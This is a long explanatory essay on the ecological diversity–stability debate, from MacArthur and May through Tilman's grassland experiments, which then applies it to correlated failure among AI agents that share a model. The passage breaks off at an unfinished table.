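# The diversity–stability hypothesis in ecology and its application to populations of AI agents

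## What ecologists meant by diversity and stability, from MacArthur to May

The diversity–stability hypothesis in ecology is the claim that a community with more species, or with more links among its species, is more stable. Ecologists have argued about it since the 1950s, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied it to AI agents. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, usually a language model with tools and a memory. A single model, the trained network that produces an agent's decisions, can drive a very large number of agents at once. A population of agents that run on the same model, or on very similar ones, is a model monoculture. The worry is that these agents will fail together more often than they would if each failed independently, which is called correlated failure. The proposed remedy is to run agents on many different models. Whether ecology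 supports that remedy depends on which kind of diversity protects which kind of stability, and ecologists have used both words in several senses.

### What the two words can mean

The simplest measure of diversity is a count of species, but a count leaves out evenness, which is how equally the individuals are divided among the species. Suppose two ponds each hold 100 fish from the same four species. The first has 25 fish of each species, while the second has 97 of one species and one of each of the others. The count is four in both ponds. In *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, Hurlbert attacked the general concept and proposed plainer quantities, including the share of all possible encounters between two individuals that would be between different species. That share is about 76% in the first pond and about 6% in the second.

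Diversity can also refer to the links between species, meaning which ones eat, compete with or help which others. The usual measure is connectance, the share of possible links that exist. A new species that interacts with only a few of those already present raises the number of species but lowers connectance.

Ecologists also use "stability" in other senses. Local stability is a system's return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Temporal stability is low variation over time relative to the average, either for a whole community or for one species; David Tilman later measured it in grassland plots. Resistance to invasion is a community's capacity to keep newcomers from establishing themselves. A community can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, populations may cycle indefinitely around an equilibrium that is not locally stable, yet no species dies out.

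Ives and Carpenter (2007), in *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems*, showed that the same simulations can support opposite conclusions about whether diversity stabilises a community, depending on how stability is defined. They assembled random communities in a simple model of competing species and measured their stability under thirteen definitions. Stability rose with the number of species under four definitions, fell under six and hardly changed under three. Communities with more species returned to equilibrium more slowly after a shock, but their combined numbers varied less over time because some species gained while others lost when the environment changed. These communities also repelled more invaders, but an invader that did get in caused more extinctions.

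### MacArthur and the paths of energy

Justus (2008), in *Emergence of the stability-diversity-complexity debate of community ecology, 1955-1975*, dates the debate from a short note by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur, *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability* (1955). MacArthur treated a food web (the network of who eats whom) as a set of routes by which energy passes from plants to top predators. When one species becomes abnormally common or rare, the less the others change, the more stable he considered the community. This sense of stability differs slightly from all three above, though it is close to local stability.

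MacArthur argued that the more paths there are through a food web, the less a disturbance to one species affects the rest. If a species becomes too common, many predators can share the surplus, and if it eats many kinds of prey, none of them suffers very much. If a species becomes too rare, predators with plenty of other foods can leave it alone and keep up their own numbers.

To put a number on this, MacArthur traced every path from the bottom of the web to the top, wrote p for the fraction of the energy that takes each path, and defined

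stability = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all the paths. Suppose a hawk eats weasels and snakes in equal amounts, the weasels live equally on mice and voles, and the snakes equally on frogs and lizards. There are four paths, each with p = ½ × ½ = ¼, and the score is log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. A single chain of one prey, one predator and one top predator scores zero. If the hawk gets nine tenths of its food from weasels, the four paths remain but the score drops to about 1.02, so the evenness of the links counts as well as their number.

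A community can reach a given stability score with many specialised species or with a few species that have broad diets. MacArthur used this to explain why Arctic and tropical communities differ. Arctic communities have so few species that even broad diets may not make them stable enough, and their populations fluctuate widely. Tropical communities have enough species to stay stable even when animals specialise.

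MacArthur's argument is weak because it makes the connection between paths and stability true by definition. He required his measure of stability to increase with the number of links, and he reached its logarithmic form, which is also the formula for entropy in information theory, by adding a requirement that he himself called arbitrary. He cited earlier work on predators that turn to other foods, but he did not measure whether populations in webs with more paths fluctuate less.

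The note also contains a proof in which the shape of the web has no effect on stability. MacArthur supposed that energy enters the web at a constant rate, that each species holds it for a constant time, and that each population rises and falls only with its food supply. Under these assumptions, every population settles at a fixed level. He concluded that real fluctuations must come from a breach of one of the assumptions, for instance when predators overeat their prey and then starve. May's later model let species act back on one another in this way, and in it the shape of the web mattered a great deal.

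### Elton's six arguments

In his 1958 book *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, the British ecologist Charles Elton argued from natural history that simple communities are easier to upset than rich ones, in that their populations fluctuate more destructively and invaders enter more easily. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, count six arguments in the book and trace how each has fared.

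Two of them concern very small systems. Mathematical models of one predator and one prey show violent swings even without outside disturbance, and in laboratory experiments such as Georgy Gause's it was hard to keep both species alive. This evidence covers only half of the comparison, because it does not show whether a system of two hundred species would be more stable.

Elton's next three arguments were comparisons between places. Invaders had devastated the wildlife of many islands, while continents, which have more species, had suffered much less. Invasions and pest outbreaks happened most often on land that people had planted. Tropical forests, the richest communities, seemed to have few outbreaks. But these places differ in more than their number of species. Farmers often bring in a foreign crop without its natural enemies, grow it alone, and kill off many of the other species that turn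 up. Ploughing and clearing also free light and nutrients that invading plants are quick to use. Elton had been tentative about the forests from the start and later withdrew the claim. After seeing more data, he thought outbreaks had been scarce only because so much of the forest was still undisturbed.

The sixth argument came closest to an experiment, because people had changed the community and an outbreak had followed. Canadian fruit growers sprayed their orchards with DDT and a fungicide against particular pests, and other pests multiplied because the sprays had also killed the insects that preyed on them. Unsprayed orchards in Canada and Britain had few pests and many natural enemies. But the growers had removed particular predators, so the outbreak may show the importance of those predators more than that of having many species.

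Later evidence on invasions is mixed. Ives and Carpenter reviewed 52 studies of diversity and stability, 37 of which manipulated diversity directly. Of the results on invasion, 85% showed that more diverse communities resisted better. Simberloff and Ricciardi, who also looked at natural communities, report that more diverse communities can be either more or less resistant, depending on the site, the group of organisms and the scale of observation.

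### May's theorem

By the early 1970s "complexity begets stability" was conventional wisdom, and most ecologists saw little use in mathematics, according to Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*. The challenge came from outside ecology, from Gardner, a student of general systems at the University of Illinois who worked under the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and tested random networks on a computer. For *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems* (1968), Gardner built systems of two to ten individually stable variables, joined them with random positive and negative effects, and varied the share of links that were missing. In systems of up to about six variables, the chance of stability rose smoothly as he removed links. From seven variables upwards, the change started to become abrupt. With ten, a system was almost certainly unstable if fewer than about 85% of the possible links were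 missing, and almost certainly stable if more were. The computer took about a minute and a quarter to check each ten-variable system, which put much larger systems out of reach. Gardner and Ashby published results for four, seven and ten variables in 1970 and suggested that large systems in general would have such a threshold.

Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, worked out in 1972 where the threshold lies. His starting point is a community of S species at equilibrium, with every population holding steady. Disturb it slightly and write xᵢ for the distance of species i from its equilibrium number. As long as the disturbances are small, the rate of change of each xᵢ is a weighted sum of all the disturbances:

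dxᵢ/dt = Mᵢ₁x₁ + Mᵢ₂x₂ + … + MᵢₛxS.

The weight Mᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i, and the square table of all these weights is the community matrix.

May filled in the table at random, except for the diagonal. He set each diagonal entry, the effect of a species on itself, to −1, so that each species on its own returns to equilibrium, and the time this takes serves as the unit of time. Every other entry has probability C, the connectance, of being nonzero. He drew the nonzero entries from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which represents the typical strength of an interaction. Because the mean is zero, one species is as likely to help another as to harm it.

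Whether the disturbances die away depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which one particular pattern of disturbance grows or shrinks: the pattern shrinks if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. A single growing pattern is enough to carry the community away from equilibrium. With no interactions at all, every eigenvalue is −1. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, give a convenient picture of what the interactions do. In a large system they spread the eigenvalues over a disc centred on −1, with radius σ√(SC). The square root appears because each species feels about SC others, and their random pushes partly cancel. The disc stays on the negative side of zero only while

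σ√(SC) < 1.

A large random community is almost certainly stable below this limit and almost certainly unstable above it. May compared his formula with Gardner and Ashby's simulations and found that they agreed to within 30%, even for systems with only four variables.

With 100 species and a connectance of 0.1, SC is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and σ must stay below about 0.32. With 400 species at the same connectance, SC is 40 and σ must stay below about 0.16, so quadrupling the number of species halves the limit on interaction strength. The limit falls only because each species now has about 40 partners instead of 10. If connectance drops to 0.025, each of the 400 species again has about 10 partners, and the limit returns to about 0.32. May similarly concluded that species that interact with many others should do so weakly, and that strong interactions should be few.

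May also noticed that the arrangement of interactions affects stability. He compared 12 species at 15% connectance with 12 species split into three separate blocks of four, each at 45%, so that SC was 1.8 in both cases. From Gardner and Ashby's simulations, he put the chance of stability at practically zero for the undivided community and at 35% for the blocks. The blocks do better because they are small. The threshold is sharp only for large systems, so a block of four on the wrong side of it still has a fair chance of being stable (about 70% here, since all three blocks must be stable and 0.7 cubed is roughly 0.35). The estimate of "practically zero" may be too low, since Gardner's earlier runs put the threshold for ten variables close to the same 15%. May thought the example had only qualitative significance, but he pointed out that many natural ecosystems do have interactions arranged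 in blocks.

May's results hold for hypothetical communities with rather special properties. He assumed an equilibrium at which every species is present, considered only small disturbances, gave every species the same self-damping, and drew the interactions independently of one another. A loss of local stability also doesn't necessarily mean that species die out. Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unpacking sublinear growth* that May's method cannot distinguish a community that loses species from one whose populations merely leave the equilibrium. May overturned the belief that complexity automatically brings stability. If large natural communities are locally stable, their make-up must differ from that of random ones.

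### What real communities might have that random ones lack

One candidate is the type of interaction. In May's matrices the mix is random, and predator–prey pairs are twice as common as pairs that help each other. Allesina and Tang worked out the limit for each type separately. With a connectance of 0.1, a σ of 0.5 and self-damping of −1, a random community can have 40 species before it becomes unstable. The limit is only 14 for a mixture of competition and mutual help, but 302 for a community made up entirely of predator–prey pairs. The limits differ because of feedback. More prey means more predators, which then reduce the number of prey, so the original disturbance shrinks. Competitors amplify a disturbance, because when one gains, the other declines, which helps the first to gain again.

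The structure of a food web also affects its stability, though not always in the direction ecologists expected. McCann (2000), in *The diversity–stability debate*, describes models with recorded feeding relationships and plausible interaction strengths that were generally more stable than random ones. Allesina and Tang changed the structure alone and got the opposite result. In their simulations, unstructured predator–prey communities were stable more often than not up to 314 species, while webs built on a standard model of realistic feeding habits were stable that often only up to 149. Patil and Meena (2026), in *Stability of large dynamical systems using Gershgorin Disc Theorem*, studied networks of 2,000 nodes in which a few hubs have far more links than the rest, a difference that average connectance hides. They found that the hubs strongly influence whether the whole network is stable.

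McCann emphasized the strength of the links between species. Field measurements show many weak interactions and a few strong ones, and he argued that the weak ones dampen the population swings caused by the strong ones. For example, a predator may feed heavily on one prey species and lightly on another that is a weaker competitor. When the predator has reduced its favourite prey, the second prey faces less competition and multiplies. The predator then shifts some of its feeding to the second prey, and the favourite recovers. Without the weak link, the predator would keep eating the favourite even when it was scarcest, and the swings would be larger. On this account, diversity helps if it adds species that respond differently, and McCann was explicit that diversity itself is not the driver.

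Allesina and Tang concluded that weak links destabilise food webs, which seems to contradict McCann, but they made a different comparison. McCann added a weak link to a strong one and looked at swings away from equilibrium. Allesina and Tang studied local stability while holding the overall spread of strengths, σ, fixed. If σ stays the same while more links are weak, the remaining links have to be stronger. In the example above, the limit is 302 species when strengths follow a bell curve, with many links near zero. It rises to almost 640 if strengths are spread evenly across a range, so that fewer are very weak. Both results can be right, but McCann's comparison is more useful to an ecologist who wants to know what an additional weak link would do to a particular community.

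The most direct attempt to reverse May's conclusion changes the way populations grow. In standard models, a small population grows exponentially, at a constant rate per head. *Diversity begets stability* (Hatton et al., 2024) proposed that growth instead follows biomass raised to a power below one, so that growth per head keeps falling as a population becomes denser. Ian Hatton, in McGill University's *Species diversity promotes ecosystem stability*, compared this to diminishing returns in economics. The team drew on six decades of data on insects, fish, mammals and other animals. In their model, competitors do not drive one another out, and communities with more species are more stable. In May's terms, each added competitor lowers the others' numbers, which strengthens their self-damping and weakens their effects on one another. The diagonal term, which May fixed at −1, therefore becomes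 more negative as species are added.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues object to how the model treats very small populations. Its growth per head rises without limit as a population approaches zero. With an exponent of three quarters, which is roughly what the data suggest, a ten-thousandfold fall in numbers makes growth per head ten times faster. Competitors therefore can never drive a species extinct, so the model's assumptions guarantee that all species coexist. When they added a rule that a species with fewer than two individuals is extinct, extra species again drove others out. The communities that remained were still more locally stable at higher diversity, so that part of the 2024 result holds.

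*Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) derives a similar kind of self-limitation from random variation across space and time, which lets any number of strongly competing species coexist in the model. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, re-examines May's argument without random matrices and disputes the broad conclusion ecologists drew from it.

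## Tilman's grassland experiments and why mixtures fluctuate less

For about two decades after May's theorem, many ecologists thought that the number of species had little to do with stability. David Tilman of the University of Minnesota revived the subject with field data from Cedar Creek, a Minnesota nature reserve. He measured the plants in real plots year after year to see how steady their total mass was, whereas May had asked whether every population in a model community returns to its equilibrium.

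### The drought of 1987–88

Tilman added nitrogen fertiliser at various rates to 207 plots in four grassland fields. Fertiliser lets a few vigorous plants crowd out the rest, so the plots came to differ widely in their number of species. Then a severe drought struck. Tilman and El Haddi (1992) reported in *Drought and biodiversity in Grasslands* that the average plot lost 47% of its plant mass and 37% of its species.

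Tilman and John Downing used the drought as a test in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands* (1994). For each plot, they compared plant mass during the drought with plant mass just before it. They expressed the loss as a proportional rate per year, so a fall from 400 to 200 grams per square metre counted the same as a fall from 200 to 100. The plots with the most species lost roughly half their mass, while those with the fewest lost more than three quarters, and the first few species accounted for most of this difference.

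Tilman (1999) reports in *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity* that total plant mass varied less from year to year in the plots with more species, even when he left out the drought years.

### Was it the fertiliser?

Thomas Givnish in 1994 and Huston in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments* (1997) objected that Tilman had manipulated nitrogen rather than diversity, which had changed as a result. Huston's "hidden treatment" is a change that accompanies the one being studied and may be the real cause of the result. The fertiliser reduced the number of species, but it also changed which species remained and how short of water they ran. A heavily fertilised plot could therefore have few species and suffer badly in a drought without the lack of species causing the damage.

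Tilman and his co-workers responded by controlling statistically for up to 20 other variables, and the effect of species number remained highly significant. Tilman, Isbell and Cowles (2014) note in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Functioning* that the controls in the 1994 study included fertiliser rate and species composition. But regression can correct only for measured variables, and it cannot easily separate the effects of possible causes that rise and fall together. Tilman conceded that any study without direct experimental control of diversity would remain open to other explanations.

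Later field evidence gives the critics some support. Bharath (2020), in *Nutrient addition increases grassland sensitivity to droughts*, found no consistent link in natural grasslands between the number of species before a drought and either the loss during it or the recovery afterwards. Experiments on sown grasslands had given a clearer result.

The most important of those sown experiments was Tilman's own. In 1994 his team divided a seven-hectare field at Cedar Creek into 168 plots, each nine metres square, and assigned each plot at random to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. They drew each plot's species at random from a pool of 18 perennials. Every plot received the same weight of seed, and the team weeded several times a year to keep the number of species as planned. Each August from 1996 to 2005 they clipped, dried and weighed strips of vegetation. The disturbance came from the weather, since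 rainfall in the growing season varied more than twofold over the decade.

*Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) measured temporal stability as a plot's average plant mass over time divided by its standard deviation. A plot that averages 200 grams per square metre with a standard deviation of 50 scores 4. Plots with more species gained mass over the decade, so the team removed that trend before calculating the standard deviation. On average, plots with 16 species were about 70% more stable than plots with one. The effect of diversity also appeared when the team split the decade into periods of two or five years.

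This design removes the fertiliser objection, because nobody used nitrogen to create the differences in diversity, but it doesn't resolve everything on Huston's list. A plot with 16 random species is more likely than a plot with two to contain some particular species with a powerful effect. Tilman and colleagues partly checked this by testing whether the presence of legumes, or of a particular type of grass, could explain the result. Plots with legumes were somewhat less stable and plots with more root mass were more stable, but the number of species still had an independent effect.

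The evidence that diversity helps plots withstand a single shock is less clear. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, which imposed an eight-week drought on sown plots, the share of plant mass lost did not depend on diversity. *Diversity enhances community recovery but not resistance* (2010) likewise reports that having more species did not make plots more resistant to drought, though plots with more species recovered much more strongly. Other sown experiments, however, have found that more diverse plots were more resistant. The evidence that diversity reduces year-to-year variation is broader. Of the 18 studies of community variability that Ives and Carpenter reviewed, 72% found less variation where there were more species.

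### A steady total made of unsteady species

From 2001 the team sorted one strip from each plot by species so they could follow each species separately. The more species a plot had, the more each one's mass varied relative to its average, which was the reverse of the result for the whole plot.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a meadow has two grasses, which yield 60 and 40 kilograms in a wet year and 40 and 60 in a dry one. Each grass's yield changes by a third or more between wet and dry years, but the meadow yields 100 kilograms every year. A farmer who cuts hay would call this meadow stable, but a botanist trying to keep one of the grasses from dying out might not.

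Much of the old dispute came from confusing these two levels. Elton had expected diversity to stabilize both the community and its species, whereas May's mathematics concerned individual populations. In an afterthought to his 1973 book, May suggested that the properties of a whole ecosystem might be more stable at high diversity while its populations were less so. Hardly anyone took this up for twenty years. The grassland results fit his suggestion, but they do not test his theorem, which concerns local rather than temporal stability. Adding species also does not always make single populations less stable, and Gross (2014) describes the effect as ambiguous.

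### Why an average fluctuates less than its parts

Take n components, each of which fluctuates with variance v (the square of the standard deviation). Let ρ be the correlation between any two of them: 1 if they always rise and fall together, 0 if they fluctuate independently. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariances of all the ordered pairs. There are n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) such covariances, each equal to ρv. To get the variance of the average, divide by n²:

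variance of the average = [nv + n(n − 1)ρv] / n² = v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With ten components, the variance falls to 0.10v if they are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 0.64v if ρ is 0.6. Adding ninety more components with ρ still at 0.6 lowers the variance to 0.604v, and it cannot fall below 0.6v however many are added.

| Components | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | v | v |
| 2 | 0.50v | 0.80v | v |
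| 10 | 0.10v | 0.64v | v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.604v | v |

The floor of ρv exists because positively correlated components share a fluctuation. We can treat each component as the sum of a part common to all of them, with variance ρv, and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)v. Averaging makes the separate parts cancel out but leaves the common part, because it moves every component in the same direction at once.

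If components tend to move in opposite directions, ρ is negative and the average is even steadier. With two components and a correlation of −1, as in the meadow, the average does not vary. But the components of a large group cannot all move in opposite directions from one another, so among ten components, the average correlation between pairs cannot be lower than −1/9.

### Is the result a statistical inevitability?

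In *The statistical inevitability of stability-diversity relationships in community ecology*, Doak, Bigger and colleagues (1998) argued that this arithmetic might explain much of what Tilman had found. They wrote that stability, when measured by the variation of a total, will "essentially always rise" with the number of species, even when the species hardly affect one another. They fitted a simple simulation to Tilman's grassland and concluded that averaging might play a substantial part there. They proposed averaging as a baseline to which ecologists could add the effects of competition and other interactions.

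Tilman and two co-authors replied in the same volume of the journal. They accepted the mechanism and named it the portfolio effect, after the investor's rule that a mixed portfolio is less volatile. What they disputed was the inevitability. The formula above assumes that when a species shrinks to a tenth of its abundance, its fluctuations shrink to a tenth as well. Real populations need not behave like that. Tilman wrote the variance of a species as

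variance = c × (average abundance)ᶻ,

where c is a constant and the exponent z has to come from observation. If N equally common species fluctuate independently and share a fixed total mass, the community is N^((z − 1)/2) times as stable as a single species on its own.

With z = 2, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to abundance, and 16 species are four times as stable as one. With z = 1, small populations fluctuate so much more, relative to their size, that the benefit of averaging disappears. With z below 1, adding species makes the total less stable. Surveys of aphids and moths in Britain gave average exponents of 1.8 and 1.5, and the sown plots at Cedar Creek gave 1.6. With an exponent of 1.6, a community of 16 species should be 2.3 times as stable as a monoculture, and each species should be about 43% less stable than it would be alone, so the same exponent accounts for both of Tilman's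 findings. The observed gain of 70% is well short of the predicted 130%, which is not surprising, since some species in a real plot are much more common than others.

Tilman was right that the benefit depends on biology, because the exponent and the correlations are properties of populations and cannot be derived from arithmetic alone. But Doak and colleagues were right that most of the benefit came from averaging. In the 207 fertilised plots, the covariances between species were negative on average, so competitors partly made up for one another's losses. This compensation offset only about a fifth of the summed variances, however, and in three of the four fields it grew weaker as the number of species rose. In the sown plots, Tilman and colleagues found no link between total covariance and diversity. They attributed the extra stability to averaging and to higher yields. The plots with 16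 species carried 180% more plant mass than the monocultures, and a larger average raises the stability score unless the fluctuations grow as fast.

### Insurance and response diversity

Averaging requires only that species fluctuate somewhat independently. Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau described a larger possible benefit in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment* (1999). The paper gave a mathematical form to the insurance hypothesis, which holds that a community with many species is more likely to contain some that do well when conditions are bad for the others. They distinguished a buffering effect, which reduces the variation in total productivity, from a performance-enhancing effect, which raises its average.

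One grass might yield 10 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry one, while another does the opposite. If wet and dry years are equally common, either grass alone averages 7 tonnes but varies between 4 and 10. A field sown half with each yields 7 tonnes every year, which is the buffering effect. If the grass that suits the weather also spreads into the space the other leaves, the yield rises above 7 and may approach 10. This performance-enhancing effect depends on the better-suited species taking over quickly enough.

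A simulation in Tilman's lecture works in a similar way. Plants compete for one resource while the temperature fluctuates at random, and each species competes best at a different temperature. As the number of species rose from one to twelve, the variance of the total fell more than twentyfold, while the stability of individual species fell by about a third. The effect was weaker in the real fields. During the 1988 drought, some species became more abundant than ever before, but the covariances show that such replacements were not generally more effective in plots with more species.

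In both examples, the protection comes from differences in how the species react. Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues named this property "response diversity" in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (2003). It is the variation in how species that contribute to the same function react to the same environmental change. *Combining field experiments and predictive models to assess potential for increased plant diversity*, a study of intensively managed pastures, treats response diversity as a requirement for the insurance effect.

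A community with many species can still have little variety in how those species respond to a disturbance. If a pasture has ten shallow-rooted grasses that each lose 80% of their mass in a drought, the whole pasture loses 80%, as it would with only one of those grasses. A pasture with equal amounts of just two species, a shallow-rooted grass that loses 80% and a deep-rooted one that loses 10%, loses 45%. The ten grasses have a correlation of 1 under drought, so in the formula for the variance of the average, the number of species has no effect.

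The same ten grasses may differ in their resistance to a fungus, and so protect the pasture against disease but not against drought. Response diversity therefore has to be assessed separately for each disturbance. The number of species is a useful guide to it when the species come from a varied pool, as they did at Cedar Creek, where Tilman's team drew from warm-season and cool-season grasses, legumes, other herbs and two woody plants. It would be a poor guide if a farmer picked ten grasses because they all thrive in wet soil.

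## The argument that varied models protect against correlated failure

If a company runs ten agents on one model, whatever causes one to fail will probably cause the rest to fail, much as a drought that kills one shallow-rooted grass will probably kill the others. Several groups of researchers have made this point about AI agents, though some draw on ecology much more than others.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the risks that arise in networks of agents. They also note that software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. This is reason enough to expect monocultures, without appealing to ecology. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the danger "monoculture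 collapse". In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are all adapted from one model. Fraudsters find a way of writing that the model misreads, so all five agents let the transactions through, and their agreement looks like strong evidence that the transactions are legitimate.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), part of the group around Hector Zenil of King's College London, write in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that competition among AI systems "mirrors natural ecosystems, where diversity fosters resilience". They take the comparison little further. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), has sixteen references, none of them a work of ecology. It also mainly recommends diversity of goals, proposing competing agents with partly overlapping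 aims. Such agents could all run on the same model.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) relies most heavily on ecology. It borrows the concept of response diversity and argues that the kind of diversity that matters depends on the failure a system has to survive. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) borrows a biological index to count the "effective number" of models. The index is based on the same entropy formula as MacArthur's stability score. Four equally common models count as four, but if one of them dominates, the count is little more than one.

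### The comparison with crop disease

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, note that the worry about many people relying on one algorithm draws on analogies to agriculture. A standard example is the Irish potato blight, which arrived in 1845. Irish farmers depended heavily on one variety, the Lumper, and grew new plants from pieces of tuber, so the plants were nearly identical genetically and very few could resist the blight.

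The blight shows the danger of genetic uniformity within one crop, which is different from having few species. Twenty kinds of wild plant growing among the potatoes would have made the field rich in species, but the potatoes would still have rotted. A mixture of potato varieties might have saved part of the crop, but only if some of them could resist that disease.

The comparison with cloned potatoes fits AI agents well in one respect, since copies of a model are even more alike than the potatoes are. But it supports only the claim that identical components share their weaknesses. It doesn't establish whether different models have different weaknesses, or how a mixed population behaves when its members affect one another.

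### What the argument has to assume

The case for running agents on many models needs four premises:

1. Agents that run on one model tend to fail together.
2. Agents that run on different models fail together much less often.
3. The harm depends on many agents failing at once.
4. Mixing models does not make the interactions between agents less stable.

May's theorem is relevant to the last of these because it concerns components that interact. The other three can be checked against evidence about how models fail.

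### Copies of one model

If an algorithm always gives the same answer to the same input, its copies all fail on the same inputs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, describes models that the vendor pymetrics supplies to employers to assess job applicants. Of these models, 42 screen for more than one company. When one of them rejects an applicant for one company, the same assessment rules that person out at the others that use it.

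Language models choose their words partly at random, so two copies may answer the same question differently. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this randomness makes copies fail separately. They built teams whose members used the same model but had different roles, and ran each team ten times with different random seeds.

In one task, an agent wrote code for 280 security-related problems while four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. Over five rounds of criticism, the teams cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs the reviewers judged fit to use, some flaws became more common from round toround, including one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to any address. Although the code and scores varied between runs, the agents kept missing the same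 kinds of flaws. Agents on one model do tend to fail together, though not every time.

### Different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. It measures how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

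Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm. More accurate models also had more errors in common. This is a problem for the argument, because the models a company would most like to combine have the most similar remaining mistakes.

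The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone, so two models may pick the same one without sharing any unusual weakness. The agreement rate also does not measure how often two models get the same question wrong.

Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that rank the same applicants for the same job and each interview their top quarter. If all the firms use one model, they choose the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If the firms rank applicants at random and independently, that share falls to 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Mixing models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but left roughly sixty times as much as independent rankings would. Some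 of the excluded applicants may be unsuited to the job, in which case rejecting them is not a failure.

The pymetrics data show a similar pattern outside a simulation. Bommasani and colleagues found that some people were rejected everywhere they applied, even when different models assessed them. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations. According to elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture*, ten applications would be enough to bring that share below 0.1% if the decisions were independent, but in practice it would take 25. Yet when Bommasani and colleagues simulated each applicant applying for every position, at least one model recommended each of them. All the models came from one vendor, so models from several vendors might differ more.

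Tieman and Markou asked whether pairs of models that differ more also share fewer errors. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how different the responses were with a file-compression program. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is two texts joined together, the distance between the texts is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

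Suppose two responses each compress to 100 bytes. If they compress to 120 bytes when joined, they share most of their patterns and the distance is 0.2. If they compress to 190 bytes, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the bytes in each response and repeated the measurement. This let them remove the part of the distance due to how often each byte appeared, leaving the part due to byte order.

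Next they gave the same models questions from ten other families of tests and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. To allow for tempting wrong answers, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect on each question. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum possible. Shared error averaged 0.167 in the least diverse band of pairs and 0.086 in the most diverse. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation between diversity and shared error was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative in all ten families.

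These results support the ecologists' distinction between variety in general and variety in response. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared almost as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least (0.139 against 0.141), so models that express different ideas may still fail alike. The compression measure has a modest correlation with shared error (−0.216, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank), and even the most diverse pairs had more errors in common than expected. This correlation also depends on the correction for byte frequencies, since the uncorrected distance went with slightly *more* shared error.

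Tieman and Markou call their evidence "pairwise and observational". They compared existing pairs of models but did not assemble teams of dissimilar models to test whether those teams failed less often. They also tested the models without the tools and memory that agents have.

Ganesh and colleagues tested teams made up of different models. In coding, one model wrote the code and another reviewed it. Certain security flaws still became more common across all six possible writer–reviewer pairings of three models. In hiring, each evaluator ran on a different model, but bias introduced through one of them still spread. In peer review, where the teams scored papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, the gap between favoured and disfavoured research areas still widened.

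Ganesh and colleagues concluded that mixing models offered no noticeable benefit against these problems. This is evidence against relying on mixed teams, but it does not show why mixing them failed to help. The models may have had the same blind spots from the start, or they may have begun with different judgements and converged through discussion. If the second cause matters more, a company could gain something by having the models work separately.

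The evidence only partly supports the second premise. Different models share fewer failures than identical copies do, but many more than independent components would. These shared failures limit how much protection variety can provide, just as positive correlation between variables limits how much averaging can reduce variance.

### One failure or ten

Suppose each of ten models has a 1% chance of failing on a given task. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the ten models are copies that always fail together, both chances are 1%.

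Real models fall between these cases. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a shared cause makes all ten models fail, and that separate failures bring each model's total chance of failure to 1%. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.5%.

| Ten models, each failing 1% of the time | All ten fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
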